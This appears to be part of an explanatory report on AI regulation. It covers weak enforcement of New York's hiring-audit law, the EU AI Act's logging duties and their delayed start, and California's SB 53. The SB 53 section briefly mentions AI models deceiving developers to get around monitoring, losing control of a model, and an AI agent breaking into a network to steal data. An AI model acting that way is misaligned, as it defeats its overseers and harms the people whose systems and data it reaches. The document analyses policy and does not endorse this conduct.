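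Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This may be consistent with the student study, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each ratio had the same small chance of falling below 0.8 as in that study, about 40% of such audits would contain at least one.

These records are also hard to use. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. They found 25 audit reports for 2023, but only 13 were followed by another in 2024.

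### When silence is cheaper

An employer with a bad audit has a reason to hide it, because publishing a ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case. The fine for hiding it is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day.

Suppose publishing the audit would add $300,000 to what the employer expects to pay in such cases. Staying silent is then cheaper unless the employer sees at least a 55% chance that the city will catch it and impose a full year's fines. The city could change this calculation by raising fines or inspecting more often. Lawmakers could also stop plaintiffs from using a published audit as evidence, but then applicants would lose some of the best proof of the harm the law is meant to expose.

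### How the city enforced the law

Employers had little reason to fear getting caught breaking New York City's AI hiring law in its first two years. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025. The auditors made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the responsible department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

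The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce this law. This works poorly because the city asks complainants to name the tool, and applicants will rarely know the name of software that the employer never disclosed.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The gap suggests that city staff did not examine the audits closely. They had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison does not cover employers that had published no audit.

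The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.) The city promised to handle complaints better, check that employers repeat their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 problems.

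The city's lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because it had hardly looked for any. It could pick 100 silent employers at random, ask what software they use and how much weight they give it, and check the answers against a demonstration of the software. If 30 were breaking the law, the true share among silent employers would probably be about 20% to 40%. This would take far less work than inspecting every employer, and it would resolve the uncertainty that the Cornell study could not.

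Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has brought a more aggressive approach from the FTC. It describes the department's work in general, which covers much more than hiring software.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its record-keeping duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure.

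| Record | What the Act requires | How long companies must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The provider describes the design, data, tests and known limits before release, and keeps the description up to date | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Logs | The system automatically records events that help people trace risks and monitor its operation | At least six months, for both the provider and the company using the system, if they control the logs |
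| Serious incidents | The provider reports them to the authorities, usually within 15 days | No separate period for the reports |

Unlike Local Law 144, the Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, so robustness testing is part of showing that a product is legal.

These duties would have closed some of the gaps in New York. A hiring tool that profiles applicants counts as high-risk no matter how much weight the employer gives its score, so the provider cannot avoid documenting its tests by persuading customers to treat the score as advice.

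The logging rules have two weaknesses, though. The Act sets out minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, but not for hiring tools. A hiring tool's log might therefore record that the software ranked an applicant on 3 March without recording the résumé it read. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If an applicant rejected in March learns why in October, the employer and the software vendor may have lawfully deleted the logs by then, unless another law requires them to keep the records longer.

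For hiring tools, the provider normally checks its own compliance. This avoids the conflict of interest of an auditor paid by its client, but it also means there is no outside audit. The regulator can demand the documents and logs and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start most of them on 2 August 2026, but it amended the Act in July to delay them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU delayed the duties partly so that companies would have the technical standards they needed to comply.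 That is a fair reason, because a company told to keep "appropriate" logs without a standard may record too little or waste money recording everything.

The duties generally don't apply to systems put on the market before the delayed dates, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor whose hiring tool is nearly ready in November 2027 therefore has a reason to release it before finishing its testing and documentation, and then to avoid redesigning it.

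### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company can't avoid these thresholds by describing its product differently.

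Under California's SB-53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will reduce the risks, and who inside the company is responsible. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that the developer must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

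The developer must follow its own framework and may not make false statements about these risks. If the developer's framework includes a commitment to run a test before release, an internal tester can tell a product manager who wants to skip it that doing so would break the law. But the company writes the framework, so its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will run this test" with "we may consider testing". SB 53 does not require an outside audit that might expose such wording, although the framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors.

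According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Each report gives the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies as critical, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer may therefore not have to report an AI agent that breaks into another company's network and steals data. California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face relies on older, general laws.

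SB 53 also protects staff who assess or manage these risks. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or managers with power to act, about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection would do much more for someone who found that a model could assist in making a biological weapon than for a tester who thought a chatbot was too flattering.

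The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer, so one violation would cost less than many launch delays. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, and a public lawsuit might do more damage than the fine.

By late 2026, what the public could see under California's law was mostly the companies' own publications. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, since they have seen Tesla's crash reports used against it in court. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether companies report everything they should.

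### What supporters and critics predict

Supporters of mandates expect these laws to help people who already want to test more. Practitioners say that citing a regulation helps them get resources, and a rule that binds every competitor should stop careless companies from gaining an advantage over careful ones. If the supporters are right, a law should work when companies cannot opt out and someone checks the results. Local Law 144 met neither condition. It may even have made competition less fair, because an employer that published a bad audit took on a legal risk that a rival could avoid by publishing nothing.

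New York's poor results are therefore weak evidence against mandates in general, but stronger evidence against relying on publicity alone and against letting companies decide whether the law covers them. *Null Compliance* points out that regulators commonly give companies this kind of discretion, so the same problem could appear elsewhere.

Critics expect companies to buy the cheapest paperwork that satisfies the rule. In New York, for example, Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores for invented applicants, so it could not show how the tool treated real ones. One auditor passed tools even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) warns that without accepted standards, claims to have audited a system are hard to verify.

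Critics also worry that auditors will be lenient with the companies that pay them. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for this. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

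In New York, the employer's control over publication may have mattered more than the auditor's fee. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained an unfavourable ratio, so auditors did report bad results. Some employers evidently kept their audits private. Assigning auditors at random would make them more independent but would not reveal audits that employers hid. Auditors would have to send every result directly to the city to prevent this, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits. The archive would still omit employers that never ordered an audit, so the city would also need to inspect some of them.
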